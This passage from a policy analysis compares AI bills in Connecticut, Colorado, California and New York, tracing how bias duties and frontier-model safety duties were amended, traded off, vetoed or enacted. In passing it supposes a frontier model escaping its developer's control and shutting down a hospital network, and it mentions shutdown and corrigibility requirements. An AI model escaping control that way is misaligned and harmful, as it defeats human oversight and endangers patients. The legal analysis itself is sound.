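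The timing suggests that the bias duties on private companies were the main obstacle. The committee had removed the corrigibility clause and the joint assessment from the 2024 bill before it stalled in the House, so those provisions can't explain why it failed there. In 2025 the bill's remaining duties on general-purpose models were slight, and Lamont still opposed it. The first draft of section 4 may have hurt the bill's reputation early on, particularly with AI companies, but removing it did not win Lamont's support.

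The House did not vote on the 2025 bill before the session ended. Some of its provisions became law through other bills. BABL AI's *Connecticut Proposes Groundbreaking AI Regulation* (2024), in a February 2026 update, lists among them stronger consumer rights over automated decisions and the crime of distributing fake intimate images. The combined act that passed in 2026 was a different bill, Senate Bill 5.

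## A bias law without frontier duties: Colorado

On May 8, 2024, the day Connecticut's legislature adjourned without passing Senate Bill 2, Colorado's legislature passed a similar bill. Its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, had co-chaired a multistate working group with James Maroney. MultiState's *Colorado Governor Receives Landmark AI Bill* describes Rodriguez's bill as mirroring Maroney's. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that Rodriguez had worked with colleagues in Connecticut on uniform language, hoping to start a national guideline. Colorado's bill also originally imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models, but Rodriguez removed those duties six days before the final vote.

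### The duties on general-purpose models

Rodriguez introduced Senate Bill 24-205 on April 10, 2024. Most of the text that the Colorado General Assembly printed that day dealt with high-risk systems. Proposed section 6-1-1604 dealt with general-purpose models. From January 2026, their developers would have had to:

- keep technical documentation on each model, including its training and testing, the results of an evaluation, its intended tasks, its architecture and its number of parameters;
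- give companies that wanted to build on the model an account of its capabilities, limitations, main design choices and training data;
- review this documentation at least once a year;
- have a policy on complying with copyright law;
- publish a detailed summary of the training content.

These duties resemble those in Connecticut's committee substitute, which had already lost the corrigibility clause and the list of five harms. Colorado's bill therefore never contained the common duty in Connecticut's first draft.

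Section 6-1-1604 would have made models more transparent, but it would have done little to prevent a catastrophe. If a developer's tests had shown that its model could help an amateur make a nerve agent, the developer would have had to record the results and explain the model's capabilities to companies building on it, though it could have withheld trade secrets. It could then have released the model without any safeguards. The section named no kind of mass harm, set no threshold of computing power, and did not require incident reports. Like Connecticut's bill, it left out models still in development and exempted open-source models with public weights.

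The first version did not specify what the evaluation should test. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), which the Judiciary Committee adopted on April 24, required developers to evaluate whether the model complied with the bill. The rest of the bill covered discrimination, disclosure and labels on AI-generated content, so a developer could have met this requirement without testing for dangerous capabilities.

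Physical danger came up mainly in the enforcement rules. Prosecutors could consider "the safety of persons or property" when deciding whether to let a company fix a violation before suing. This was one of six factors, along with the company's size and the number of violations, and it did not require developers to take any steps before an accident.

### The amendment of May 2

At the bill's first hearing, everyone who testified except a group of students wanted the committee to amend or kill the bill, according to TSS Colorado's *Legislators give first nod to precedent-setting artificial intelligence regulation bill* (2024). Business groups and state agencies complained that legislators were rushing a bill with vague definitions through the last two weeks of the session. The governor's technology office and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce both suggested a task force instead. The state's main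 union federation, the AFL-CIO, also opposed the bill, but because it thought the bill left companies to regulate themselves.

One objection did concern general-purpose models. Logan Cerkovnik, the founder of the start-up Thumper.AI, called the bill a de facto ban on releasing open-source models. Section 6-1-1604 exempted most of these models, but the exemption didn't cover a separate duty to mark AI-generated images, audio and video. A developer can hardly guarantee such marks once other people can alter its model.

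The committee kept the section, but its amendment dropped the requirements to document a model's architecture and explain the main design choices. On May 2 Rodriguez replaced the whole text again. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Floor Amendment* (2024) contains no section on general-purpose models and no duty to mark synthetic content. It also changed the bias rules considerably.

| | Committee version, April 24 | Floor version, May 2 |
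|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary | No separate duties |
| AI-generated content | Developers must mark it | No duty |
| Decisions on parole, sentencing and utilities | Covered | Not covered |
| Results of the impact assessment | People affected by a decision receive them or a link | No such right |
| Deployers with fewer than 50 staff | Full duties | Exempt from risk programmes and assessments, on conditions |
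| Banks and insurers | Full duties | In compliance if they follow equivalent rules |
| A person the decision goes against | May appeal | May also learn the reasons and correct wrong data |
| Enforcers | Attorney general and district attorneys | Attorney general alone |
| Start of the bias duties | October 2025 | February 2026 |

The amendment gives no reasons. MultiState says lawmakers wanted to narrow the bill's scope, and the other changes fit that explanation. Rodriguez was cutting wherever he could, including in the bias rules, and there is no sign that he singled out the model section as a threat to them. But he also added rights to an explanation and to correct wrong data, so not all the changes favoured business.

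Some supporters of AI regulation thought he had cut too much. *Is this bill worth signing?*, a commentary published the day after the bill passed, said the bill had lost nearly all its meaningful transparency protections, including requirements to document models and describe their training data. The criticism was fair for general-purpose models but overstated for high-risk systems. The developer of a hiring tool still had to give the employer a summary of the types of data used in training, although the public would not see it.

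Legislators also narrowed the definition of algorithmic discrimination. On May 2 it still meant any condition in which the use of an AI system "materially increases the risk" of unlawful treatment or impact. In the version that the General Assembly printed with the House committee's amendments, the use of the system had to result in such treatment. Companies still had to take reasonable care against foreseeable risks.

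### The votes and the enacted duties

The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records the votes:

| Date (2024) | Body | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 24 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 3 | 2 |
| May 3 | Senate | 23 | 11 |
| May 4 | House State, Civic, Military, and Veterans Affairs Committee | 7 | 4 |
| May 8 | House | 41 | 22 |
| May 8 | Senate, on the House's version | 28 | 7 |

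All nine sponsors were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *CO SB205* (2024). Only the first vote in the table came before Rodriguez removed the model section. Neither chamber took a final vote on a version that contained it, so the roll calls can't show whether removing it won any support.

The removal did not satisfy the critics. Two days later, bankers, property insurers, hospitals, the state chamber of commerce and the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado asked the House committee for further changes, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024). The AFL-CIO and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill outright. Banks, insurers and hospitals are mainly users of AI systems, so they would have had more reason to worry about the duties on deployers than about the removed section.

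The act's central duties were the reasonable care, impact assessments and notices that the supermarket example illustrated. It also required several other things of the supermarket chain and its software supplier:

- The chain had to run a risk management programme that set out which staff looked for discrimination, how they did it and what they did about it. The programme had to be reasonable in light of a recognised standard, such as the federal AI Risk Management Framework, and of the chain's size.
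- At least once a year, the chain had to check that the tool was not in fact discriminating.
- Both companies had to publish a statement on the types of high-risk systems they sold or used and how they managed the risk of discrimination. The chain also had to describe the information it collected.
- If the chain discovered that the tool had discriminated, it had ninety days to tell the attorney general. A supplier that made such a discovery also had to warn its other known customers.
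- Anyone offering an AI system that interacts with consumers had to make sure they knew it was an AI system, unless that was obvious.

A company that followed the rules for its role would have had a legal presumption that it had used reasonable care. The attorney general could have treated a violation as a deceptive trade practice.

The Colorado act's reporting duty is the nearest equivalent to California's rule on critical safety incidents, but it covers only discrimination. The act would not have required a report if a frontier model had escaped its developer's control and shut down a hospital network without discriminating against anyone.

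A few phrases in the Colorado General Assembly's enrolled text go beyond bias. Developers had to describe the "known harmful or inappropriate uses" of a high-risk system to the companies that used it. The exemption for chatbots applied only if their use policy prohibited "discriminatory or harmful" content. As part of its defense, a company could show that it had found a violation through red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. These provisions might have encouraged some general safety work, but none required companies to look for catastrophic risks or reduce them.

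### From signature to replacement

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former technology entrepreneur, signed the act on May 17, 2024, but wrote in his signing letter that he had reservations. He was concerned about the burden of compliance and a patchwork of state laws. He also objected that the act regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent, whereas discrimination laws, he said, generally focus on intentional conduct. This understates the reach of existing law, as *Griggs* shows. But he was objecting to the core of the bias rules, and he asked legislators to reconsider that approach before the act took effect.

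Rodriguez had presented the long wait as an advantage. At the first hearing he told the committee that legislators would have another year to "come back and do tweaks". He compared the bill to Colorado's privacy law, which took three years to make, including a year for the attorney general's office to work out the rules. The wait also gave opponents two more legislative sessions to weaken the act before any company had to comply.

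A task force met after the signing and made recommendations. By April 2025 Rodriguez had an amending bill, Senate Bill 25-318. Colorado Politics (2025) listed the changes that legislators were under pressure to make. They included:

- focusing the rules on developers of high-risk systems, and easing them for smaller businesses that use other companies' software;
- relying on traditional enforcement by the attorney general in place of proactive disclosure;
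- tying a consumer's right of appeal to official investigations of discrimination.

Rodriguez thought a draft covered 90 percent of what the governor wanted, but technology companies and civil-rights groups could not agree. He withdrew the bill in early May, and the original act remained law with its February 2026 start date.

Polis called a special session in August 2025, mainly to deal with the state's budget. Rodriguez used it to try again with Senate Bill 25B-004, sponsored in the House by Representatives Brianna Titone and Jennifer Bacon. The bill would have replaced the 2024 provisions with new ones for "algorithmic decision systems", which the Colorado General Assembly's summary defines broadly enough to include software that uses statistical modelling or data analytics. AARP, which represents older Americans, testified in support (Colorado General Assembly, 2025). Legislators again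 could not agree on new rules, so they reduced the bill to a postponement of the start date to June 30, 2026.

In April 2026, less than three months before that date, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, and the US Justice Department intervened in the case. President Trump had already criticised Colorado's law in an executive order. xAI develops frontier models, but its suit did not challenge frontier regulation, because the act imposed no frontier duties.

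The next month the legislature passed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, and Polis signed it. Rodriguez, who sponsored this bill too, told a Senate committee that the 2024 law could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" technology companies had spent, News From The States reported. Kiowa County Press' *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* adds that he was unhappy with the narrower bill and described it as a response to the Trump administration's different approach to AI.

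### What the replacement dropped and kept

| Duty in the 2024 act | In the 2026 act |
|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Dropped |
| Risk management programme | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Dropped |
| Detailed public statements on the use of AI | Dropped |
| Notice that an AI system is involved | Kept |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Kept, with further information on request |
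| Correction of wrong personal data | Kept |
| Human review | Kept |
| Record-keeping | Kept, but with no impact assessments to file |

The surviving duties mostly help one person at a time. If the supermarket's tool rejects a mother because of a gap in her work history, she can learn that the software played a part, find out why it ranked her low and ask a human to review the decision. It would be hard for her to discover that the tool also marked down hundreds of other mothers.

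Colorado has thus moved closer to the position of the 2024 act's opponents. Senator Kevin Van Winkle, a Republican who voted against the bill in committee, argued at the time that existing laws made discrimination illegal, whether by a person or a machine. Those laws still apply to the supermarket. The 2024 act would have made violations easier to find by requiring companies to search for them and keep the results. The new act leaves more of that work to rejected applicants and their lawyers.

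### A whistleblower bill in 2025

The closest Colorado came to a frontier law was probably House Bill 25-1212, which legislators considered in 2025. It would have protected workers at AI developers who reported risks to public safety. Such protections can help reveal a potential catastrophe, since engineers may know about a dangerous model long before regulators do. California's Senate Bill 53 includes similar protections. But the Colorado bill would not have required developers to publish a frontier framework, and it did not become law.

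The whistleblower bill and Rodriguez's attempt to amend the 2024 act failed in the same session, probably by coincidence. The two bills were separate, and the changes to the act that Colorado Politics listed concerned small businesses, enforcement and appeals, not whistleblowers or frontier models. There is no evidence that anyone offered the whistleblower bill in exchange for votes on the bias law.

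### Did bundling defeat the 2024 law?

The sequence of events rules out the simplest version of the theory that the act's main duties never took effect because its sponsors tried to regulate both discrimination and powerful models at once. Rodriguez removed the model duties on May 2, 2024, before either chamber passed the bill, and the section he removed dealt with documentation and copyright rather than catastrophe. Polis's reservations, the failed amendments, the postponement, the lawsuit and the replacement all came later, when the act contained no catastrophe duty.

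The replacement is also hard to explain with this theory. If frontier rules had been causing the opposition to an otherwise popular bias law, legislators could have cut those rules and kept the rest. They had effectively tried that in 2024 by dropping the model section, but the opposition continued. In 2026 they cut the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments, which were the most demanding parts of the bias law itself.

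It is harder to dismiss the looser theory that technology companies fought Colorado's act partly because they feared any successful state law would encourage others, including frontier laws. Some of the money Rodriguez complained about may have come from companies with that motive, but his remarks don't show this, and he had an interest in blaming lobbyists for the defeat of his own law. A simpler explanation, based on the complaints on record, is that many businesses, some of them small, would have had to comply, and the governor shared their concerns from the start.

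Comparing Connecticut with Colorado gives little support to the idea that unbundling helps, because the governors' different responses explain the 2024 results better than the bills' duties on general-purpose models do. Connecticut's bill kept some of those duties after the committee stage and died, while Colorado's lost them and passed. But Governor Lamont of Connecticut threatened a veto, and cutting back the duties in 2025 did not win him over, whereas Governor Polis signed Colorado's bill despite his doubts.

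## Separate bills in the same sessions: California

California's legislators wrote bias rules and catastrophe rules as separate bills from the start. They debated both kinds in each session from 2024 to 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, decided on the bills that passed. The catastrophe bills did better. Newsom vetoed the first one in 2024 and signed a weaker one in 2025. No broad bias bill reached him in those years, though in 2026 he signed a narrower one on firing and discipline at work.

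Bills that start in the Senate are labeled SB, and those that start in the Assembly, the lower house, are labeled AB.

| Year | Frontier models | Decisions about people |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | AB 331 stalled in committee |
| 2024 | SB 1047 passed, and Newsom vetoed it | AB 2930 died without a Senate floor vote |
| 2025 | SB 53 became law | The author of AB 1018 paused it, and Newsom vetoed SB 7 |
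| 2026 | SB 813 and AB 1405, on AI audits, became law | AB 1018 stalled again, and SB 947 became law |

### A bill that could block a release

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was far stricter than the frontier law California has now. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025) summarises what their developers would have had to do:

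- before training, put cybersecurity safeguards in place, make sure they could shut the model down completely, and take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm;
- before release, assess whether the model could cause or enable such harm, and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable;
- hire an outside auditor to check that they complied.

A new state board would have issued guidance, set standards for the audits and updated the definition of a covered model. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train such a model. None of these duties concerned discrimination in decisions about people.

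The penalties for harm rose with the cost of the model. A developer that spent $100 million on computing could have owed up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a later one. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, whatever the model cost.

Late amendments removed a proposed Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, 2024, and the Senate then approved the amended text 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

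### Was the veto message an invitation?

Newsom objected to SB 1047's criteria for which models to regulate. He wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" or involved critical decisions or sensitive data.

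These criteria resemble the ones that define the scope of a bias bill. Colorado's act, for example, which Governor Polis had signed four months earlier, applied to high-risk systems that make consequential decisions. A legislator could have read the message as a request for a single law that regulated AI by its use and covered both discrimination and catastrophe.

The rest of the message makes this reading unlikely. Newsom next complained that SB 1047 applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them. Adding a chapter on hiring tools would not have met this objection, because the catastrophe duties would still have applied to a large model that summarised emails and not to a small one that designed viruses. Wiener would have had to change the trigger of the catastrophe rule, for example by covering any model that helps to run a power grid.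 Newsom then discussed national security and threats to critical infrastructure, so he probably had settings like power grids in mind rather than job interviews and mortgages.

His later decisions also count against the idea of an invitation. After the veto, he commissioned a report on frontier models alone. He then signed SB 53, which still selects models by the computing power used in training and applies wherever customers use them. If his decisive objection in 2024 had been that the bill didn't consider how models were used, he would have had the same reason to veto SB 53. He more likely signed SB 53 because it required much less of companies.

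### From the expert report to SB 53

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published its final report in June 2025. Newsom had chosen three people to lead the group: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The report dealt with transparency, incident reporting, independent evaluation and which developers a law should cover.

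It advised policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what earlier technology already made possible. If a search engine finds the same instructions for making a poison, a model that repeats them adds little danger. SB 53 follows this advice by leaving out of its definition of catastrophic risk any information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

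Wiener added the transparency duties to SB 53 in July, a few weeks after the report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved the bill by 10 votes to 0, but Wiener then narrowed it further to meet opponents' concerns. By early September the amendments had:

- removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030;
- raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million;
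- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- taken away the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers;
- made assessments of models used in-house confidential, with summaries going to the state's emergency office;
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

The last change at least partly explains why the act does not cover incidents like the hack involving OpenAI that Pho described. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) blamed technology industry lobbying for weakening the bill.

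Wiener therefore got the frontier bill passed by making concessions within the bill itself. He gave up audits, penalties and coverage, all of which concerned frontier developers. Newsom signed the act in September 2025, and New York and Illinois later used it as a model.

### Whistleblowers and a public computing cluster

SB 53 combines its frontier duties with protections for certain whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Both ideas came from SB 1047. They were the substance of SB 53 when the Senate first passed it, 37 to 0, before the July amendments.

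The whistleblower rules help to enforce the frontier duties. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have evidence that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. An engineer who learned that her employer had skipped the bioweapons tests set out in its own framework could use these protections. If she learned instead that the model marked down women's job applications, she would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

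CalCompute is less related to the rest of the act. It would give researchers access to computing power that usually only large companies can afford, and the University of California would house it if possible. A fourteen-member consortium must send the legislature a plan by January 2027. Four members come from universities and laboratories, three from labour organisations and three from public-interest groups, and four are technical experts. The consortium depends on funding from the legislature.

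A legislator who did not care about loss of control could still have wanted a public cluster. The order of events seems to fit Gilbert's description of a rider, because the Senate approved the popular parts unanimously before Wiener added the contested ones. But the committee's 10 to 0 vote suggests that the frontier duties were popular too, and nobody knows how they would have fared in a separate bill. Briffault's doubts about distinguishing riders from logrolls apply here.

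This package did not tie a bias rule to a catastrophe rule. Under the act, CalCompute should advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", but this aim applies to a research facility and does not require developers to test for discrimination. Connecticut's bill of the same year combined bias rules with a computing cluster for medical research, so public investment in computing can accompany either kind of regulation.

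### The broad bias bill

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat, had started earlier than Wiener with AB 331 of 2023, which would have required developers and deployers of automated decision tools to write yearly impact assessments. It stalled in the Assembly's appropriations committee. She tried again in 2024 with AB 2930, which passed the Assembly. In the last week of the session, the same week SB 1047 passed, she narrowed the bill to employment, but the Senate still did not vote on it.

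Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's 2025 bill, AB 1018, covered automated systems that businesses and government agencies use in decisions such as those about jobs, apartment leases and school admissions. Her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) said the bill was meant to protect people from discrimination by having these systems tested for bias. An early version, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1018* (2025), would also have amended section 51 of the Civil Code, the state's main ban on discrimination by businesses.

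AB 1018 passed the Assembly 50 to 16 in June, the Senate Judiciary Committee 11 to 2 in July, and Senate Appropriations 5 to 2 in August, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025). Bauer-Kahan nevertheless paused the bill on September 12, hours before the session was due to end. CalMatters reported that she wanted more time for talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributed the delay partly to the tech industry's concerns.

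Bauer-Kahan had cut most of the bill's requirements to look for discrimination by the time it came back in August 2026. The versions in CalMatters' *AB 1018* (2026) show much of the change, and the Orange County Business Council's notice to members, *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), explains the last round of amendments.

| | AB 1018 in 2025 | AB 1018 in late August 2026 |
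|---|---|---|
| Developers | Evaluate the system's performance and share the results | Supply instructions and technical information |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Opting out of the automated system | Allowed | No such right |
| Disclosure after a decision | For any covered decision | Only if the outcome is adverse |
| Appeal | For any covered decision | Only if the outcome is adverse |

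The final version also excluded spreadsheets, calculators and spam filters by name, which addressed one of the fears Rice and colleagues recorded among industry representatives. AB 1018 had become much like the law Colorado adopted that May.

The Orange County Business Council called these cuts meaningful improvements but still opposed the bill, citing the cost of compliance, the risk of lawsuits and a patchwork of state rules. On August 30 the Senate placed the bill on third reading, the last stage before a floor vote. CalMatters lists no later action. The two-year session ended the next day, so Bauer-Kahan could not carry the bill over again and would have to introduce a new one.

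AB 1018 had no duties on frontier models, so bundling with frontier rules can't explain its failure. The objections came from businesses that use automated decisions, as in Colorado, and they continued after the bill had lost its most expensive requirements.

### A narrower bill for employees

Senator Jerry McNerney, another Democrat, proposed a narrower bill in 2025. SB 7, nicknamed the No Robo Bosses Act, would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people. It was partly a bias rule, since it would also have banned employers from using such software to infer a worker's religion or other protected characteristics, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025).

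Newsom vetoed SB 7 on October 13, 2025. According to HR Dive, a news site for personnel managers, he shared McNerney's concern but objected that the bill required notices from any business using "even the most innocuous tools". A year earlier he had complained that SB 1047 covered the most basic functions. He found both bills too broad, although SB 1047's trigger was based on size and SB 7's on use. Wiener would therefore probably have gained little by using the scope of a bias bill.

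In February 2026, McNerney introduced SB 947, which he said met the governor's concerns (MLex, *California senator reintroduces No Robo Bosses Act after last year's veto*, 2026). The bill distinguishes between relying solely and relying primarily on software, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). If the supermarket chain uses software to score its cashiers, for example, it may not fire one on the score alone. If the score is the primary reason, a human must corroborate it. The chain must then give the cashier a notice about the software along with the decision and, on request, describe the data behind it.

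The rules on reliance apply to discipline and dismissal, so they would not affect the chain's ranking of job applicants. They also don't require the employer to look for discrimination, although a manager who checks a score may notice that it is unfair.

The Assembly passed SB 947 by 53 votes to 14 and the Senate by 28 to 10, according to Sen. McNerney's office. Newsom signed it on September 30, the last possible day, and it takes effect in July 2027. The legislature also passed SB 503, a bias rule for one industry. According to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), it requires reasonable efforts to identify clinical software that could have biased effects on patients.

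Politics may explain the change from veto to signature just as well as the new wording does. Newsom was expected to run for president, and unions had said that how he handled nine AI bills would affect their support. He signed seven of them, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026).

### Rules from two agencies

While these bills were pending, two state agencies wrote rules on automated decisions under laws they already enforced. The Civil Rights Council's regulations, which took effect in October 2025, apply California's ban on employment discrimination to software. An employer can be liable if a ranking tool screens out a protected group without a good enough justification. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years. They don't have to test for bias, but a court may consider whether they did.

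The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations cover a wider range of decisions, including those on loans, housing, education, jobs and health care. From January 2027, businesses must tell people before using software for such a decision, explain its use on request, and in some cases let people opt out. The rules apply only if the software replaces or nearly replaces human judgement. If the supermarket's managers study the applications themselves and treat the ranking as one factor, the rules may not cover the tool. The rules also exempt government agencies and many small firms.

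Together the two sets of rules provide some of what Bauer-Kahan wanted, especially for job applicants. But they do not require developers to evaluate their products, and outside employment they offer little help to a person rejected by a government agency's software. Bauer-Kahan evidently thought a law was still necessary, because she kept working on AB 1018 after both agencies had finished their rules.

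Opponents also used the regulations to argue against new bills. Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*, an article by a law firm that represents employers, says that Newsom thought SB 7 partly duplicated existing regulation. The Orange County Business Council made a similar argument against AB 1018. This argument had limited force, because Newsom signed SB 947 a year later, when the same regulations were still in place.

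Civil-rights and privacy law already gave California regulators power over biased hiring tools, but no state agency had a comparable power to make frontier developers publish a safety framework. Wiener needed a new law to impose that requirement. Regulators could put part of Bauer-Kahan's bill into effect even if it failed, which probably made it easier for legislators to let the bias bill wait.

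### Was one bill traded for the other?

The timing could suggest a deal. In August 2024, SB 1047 passed and AB 2930 died within a few days of each other. In September 2025, Bauer-Kahan paused AB 1018 while SB 53 was heading for passage. She was in a position to bargain because she chaired the Assembly committee that held its final hearing on SB 53 on September 11, the day before the pause. Wiener sat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, which had approved AB 1018 in July.

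These facts don't establish a trade. Wiener voted for AB 1018 in that committee, and Bauer-Kahan's committee had already backed SB 53 with no votes against, so neither bill seems to have needed a favour from the other's author. Bauer-Kahan's stated reasons for the pause were the governor's doubts and the number of opponents, both of which were problems with AB 1018 itself that the 2026 amendments addressed. By contrast, the unions that judged Newsom on nine bills together in 2026 openly said they were doing so.

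The two camps cooperated most closely in 2026, on audits. In June, Bauer-Kahan and McNerney, who had written the main bills on automated decisions, presented a pair of bills together (Webster, *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*, 2026). Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. McNerney's SB 813 has a state agency set the rules for independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess the risks of AI systems and models. Newsom signed both. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with such a system, after Connecticut and Virginia.

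Here two sponsors did coordinate separate bills in one session, although both bills were about auditing and neither was traded for the other. Under the resulting system, a registered auditor might test a hiring tool for bias, and a verification organisation might examine a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. But *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, an article on McNerney's website, describes the review as voluntary. SB 53 and AB 1018 had both lost their compulsory audits by then, so companies can still decline to have their systems checked for either kind of harm.

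## Frontier laws passed on their own: New York and Illinois

On June 12, 2025, the New York Senate passed a catastrophe rule, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), and a bias rule, the New York AI Act. The Assembly passed the RAISE Act the same day but did not vote on the New York AI Act that year or in the 2026 session. Illinois has enacted both kinds of rule, with a short law banning AI discrimination at work in 2024 and a frontier law in 2026.

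### The RAISE Act that the legislature passed

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047, the California bill Newsom had vetoed, than to the one he signed that September. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. According to the law firm Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025), a large developer's main duties were to write a safety protocol, build in safeguards against unreasonable risks of critical harm, and hold back any model whose release would create such a risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The maximum penalties were the same as SB 1047's for a model that cost $100 million to train.

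New York's governor can ask the legislature to delay sending a bill for signature. Plural's bill-tracking page, *S 6953*, shows that the Senate did not deliver the RAISE Act to Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, until December 9, six months after it passed. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Hochul proposed chapter amendments that rewrote the whole act and treated them as her best offer, but legislators thought they weakened it too much to accept. Legislative leaders eventually got her to strengthen the proposal, and she signed the act on December 19 on the understanding that the legislature would replace most of its text in the new year.

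Hochul wrote in a memo that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Like Newsom in 2024, she objected to the frontier duties themselves.

### What the chapter amendment changed

Legislators introduced the chapter amendment on January 6, 2026, the day before the new session began. The Senate passed it 58 to 1 on January 28, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. The Assembly passed it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27. The act takes effect in January 2027.

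| | June 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the full set of duties | Those that spend over $100 million on computing | Those with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban; large developers must follow their own frontier framework |
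| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight office | None | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Most of the new text comes from California's SB 53. The revenue threshold will matter most to young companies. Suppose a start-up with $200 million in revenue spends $150 million on computing to train a frontier model. Under the first version it would have had all the duties of a large developer. Under the amended act it must publish a basic transparency report and report safety incidents, but it doesn't need a frontier framework.

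The amendment also strengthened the act in some ways. Lowering the casualty threshold brought more risks within the definition, and the new office can write rules, including rules that require further reports, which California's emergency office cannot do. Large developers each pay a proportionate share of the office's costs. They must also file a statement that names their owners and a contact person, or pay $1,000 for each day they are late. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the attorney general enforces the main duties and that the act gives private individuals no right to sue.

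Earlier drafts of the RAISE Act had also required outside audits and protected whistleblowers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final act does neither. Gounardes and Bores thus made many of the same concessions Wiener had made in California, but they kept the short deadline for incident reports.

### The New York AI Act

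The sponsor of the New York AI Act (S 1169) was Senator Kristen Gonzalez, a Democrat who chaired the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee. Michaelle Solages sponsored it in the Assembly. The bill was stricter than Colorado's 2024 act in several ways. The New York State Senate's *S. 1169--B*, the last version, would have required the following of a supermarket chain that used software to rank job applicants:

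- tell applicants about the software at the start, and again within ten days of using it for a decision;
- have a trained person with the authority to change the result review every decision;
- let applicants contest a decision, and answer them within 45 days;
- hire an independent auditor within six months of first using the software, again a year later, and then every two years;
- send the audits to the Department of Financial Services along with an impact assessment.

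The software's developer would have needed an audit every year. Neither company could have hired an auditor that had done any other work for it in the previous twelve months. If an outside audit would have cost more than 1 percent of a company's market value, the company could have had one of its own employees do it.

The New York bill's most unusual feature was a legal presumption against companies in lawsuits, whereas Colorado's act had one in favour of companies that followed its rules. If the attorney general sued and the company asked the court to dismiss the case, the court would have had to presume that the software had broken the law and caused the alleged harm. The company would have needed "clear and convincing" evidence to rebut this, and an audit alone would not have been enough.

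An earlier version also let individuals sue. The official summary of the last version mentions only the attorney general as an enforcer. But the bill still made failing to take reasonable care an unlawful practice under the state's Human Rights Law, which people can already enforce in court, so a rejected applicant might have been able to sue.

### Two Senate votes and no Assembly vote

The sponsors of the RAISE Act and the New York AI Act amended both bills in Gonzalez's committee on June 9, 2025, and the Senate passed both three days later. The Assembly substituted the Senate's RAISE Act for its own copy and passed it within hours, but referred the New York AI Act to the Ways and Means Committee, where it stayed for the rest of the year.

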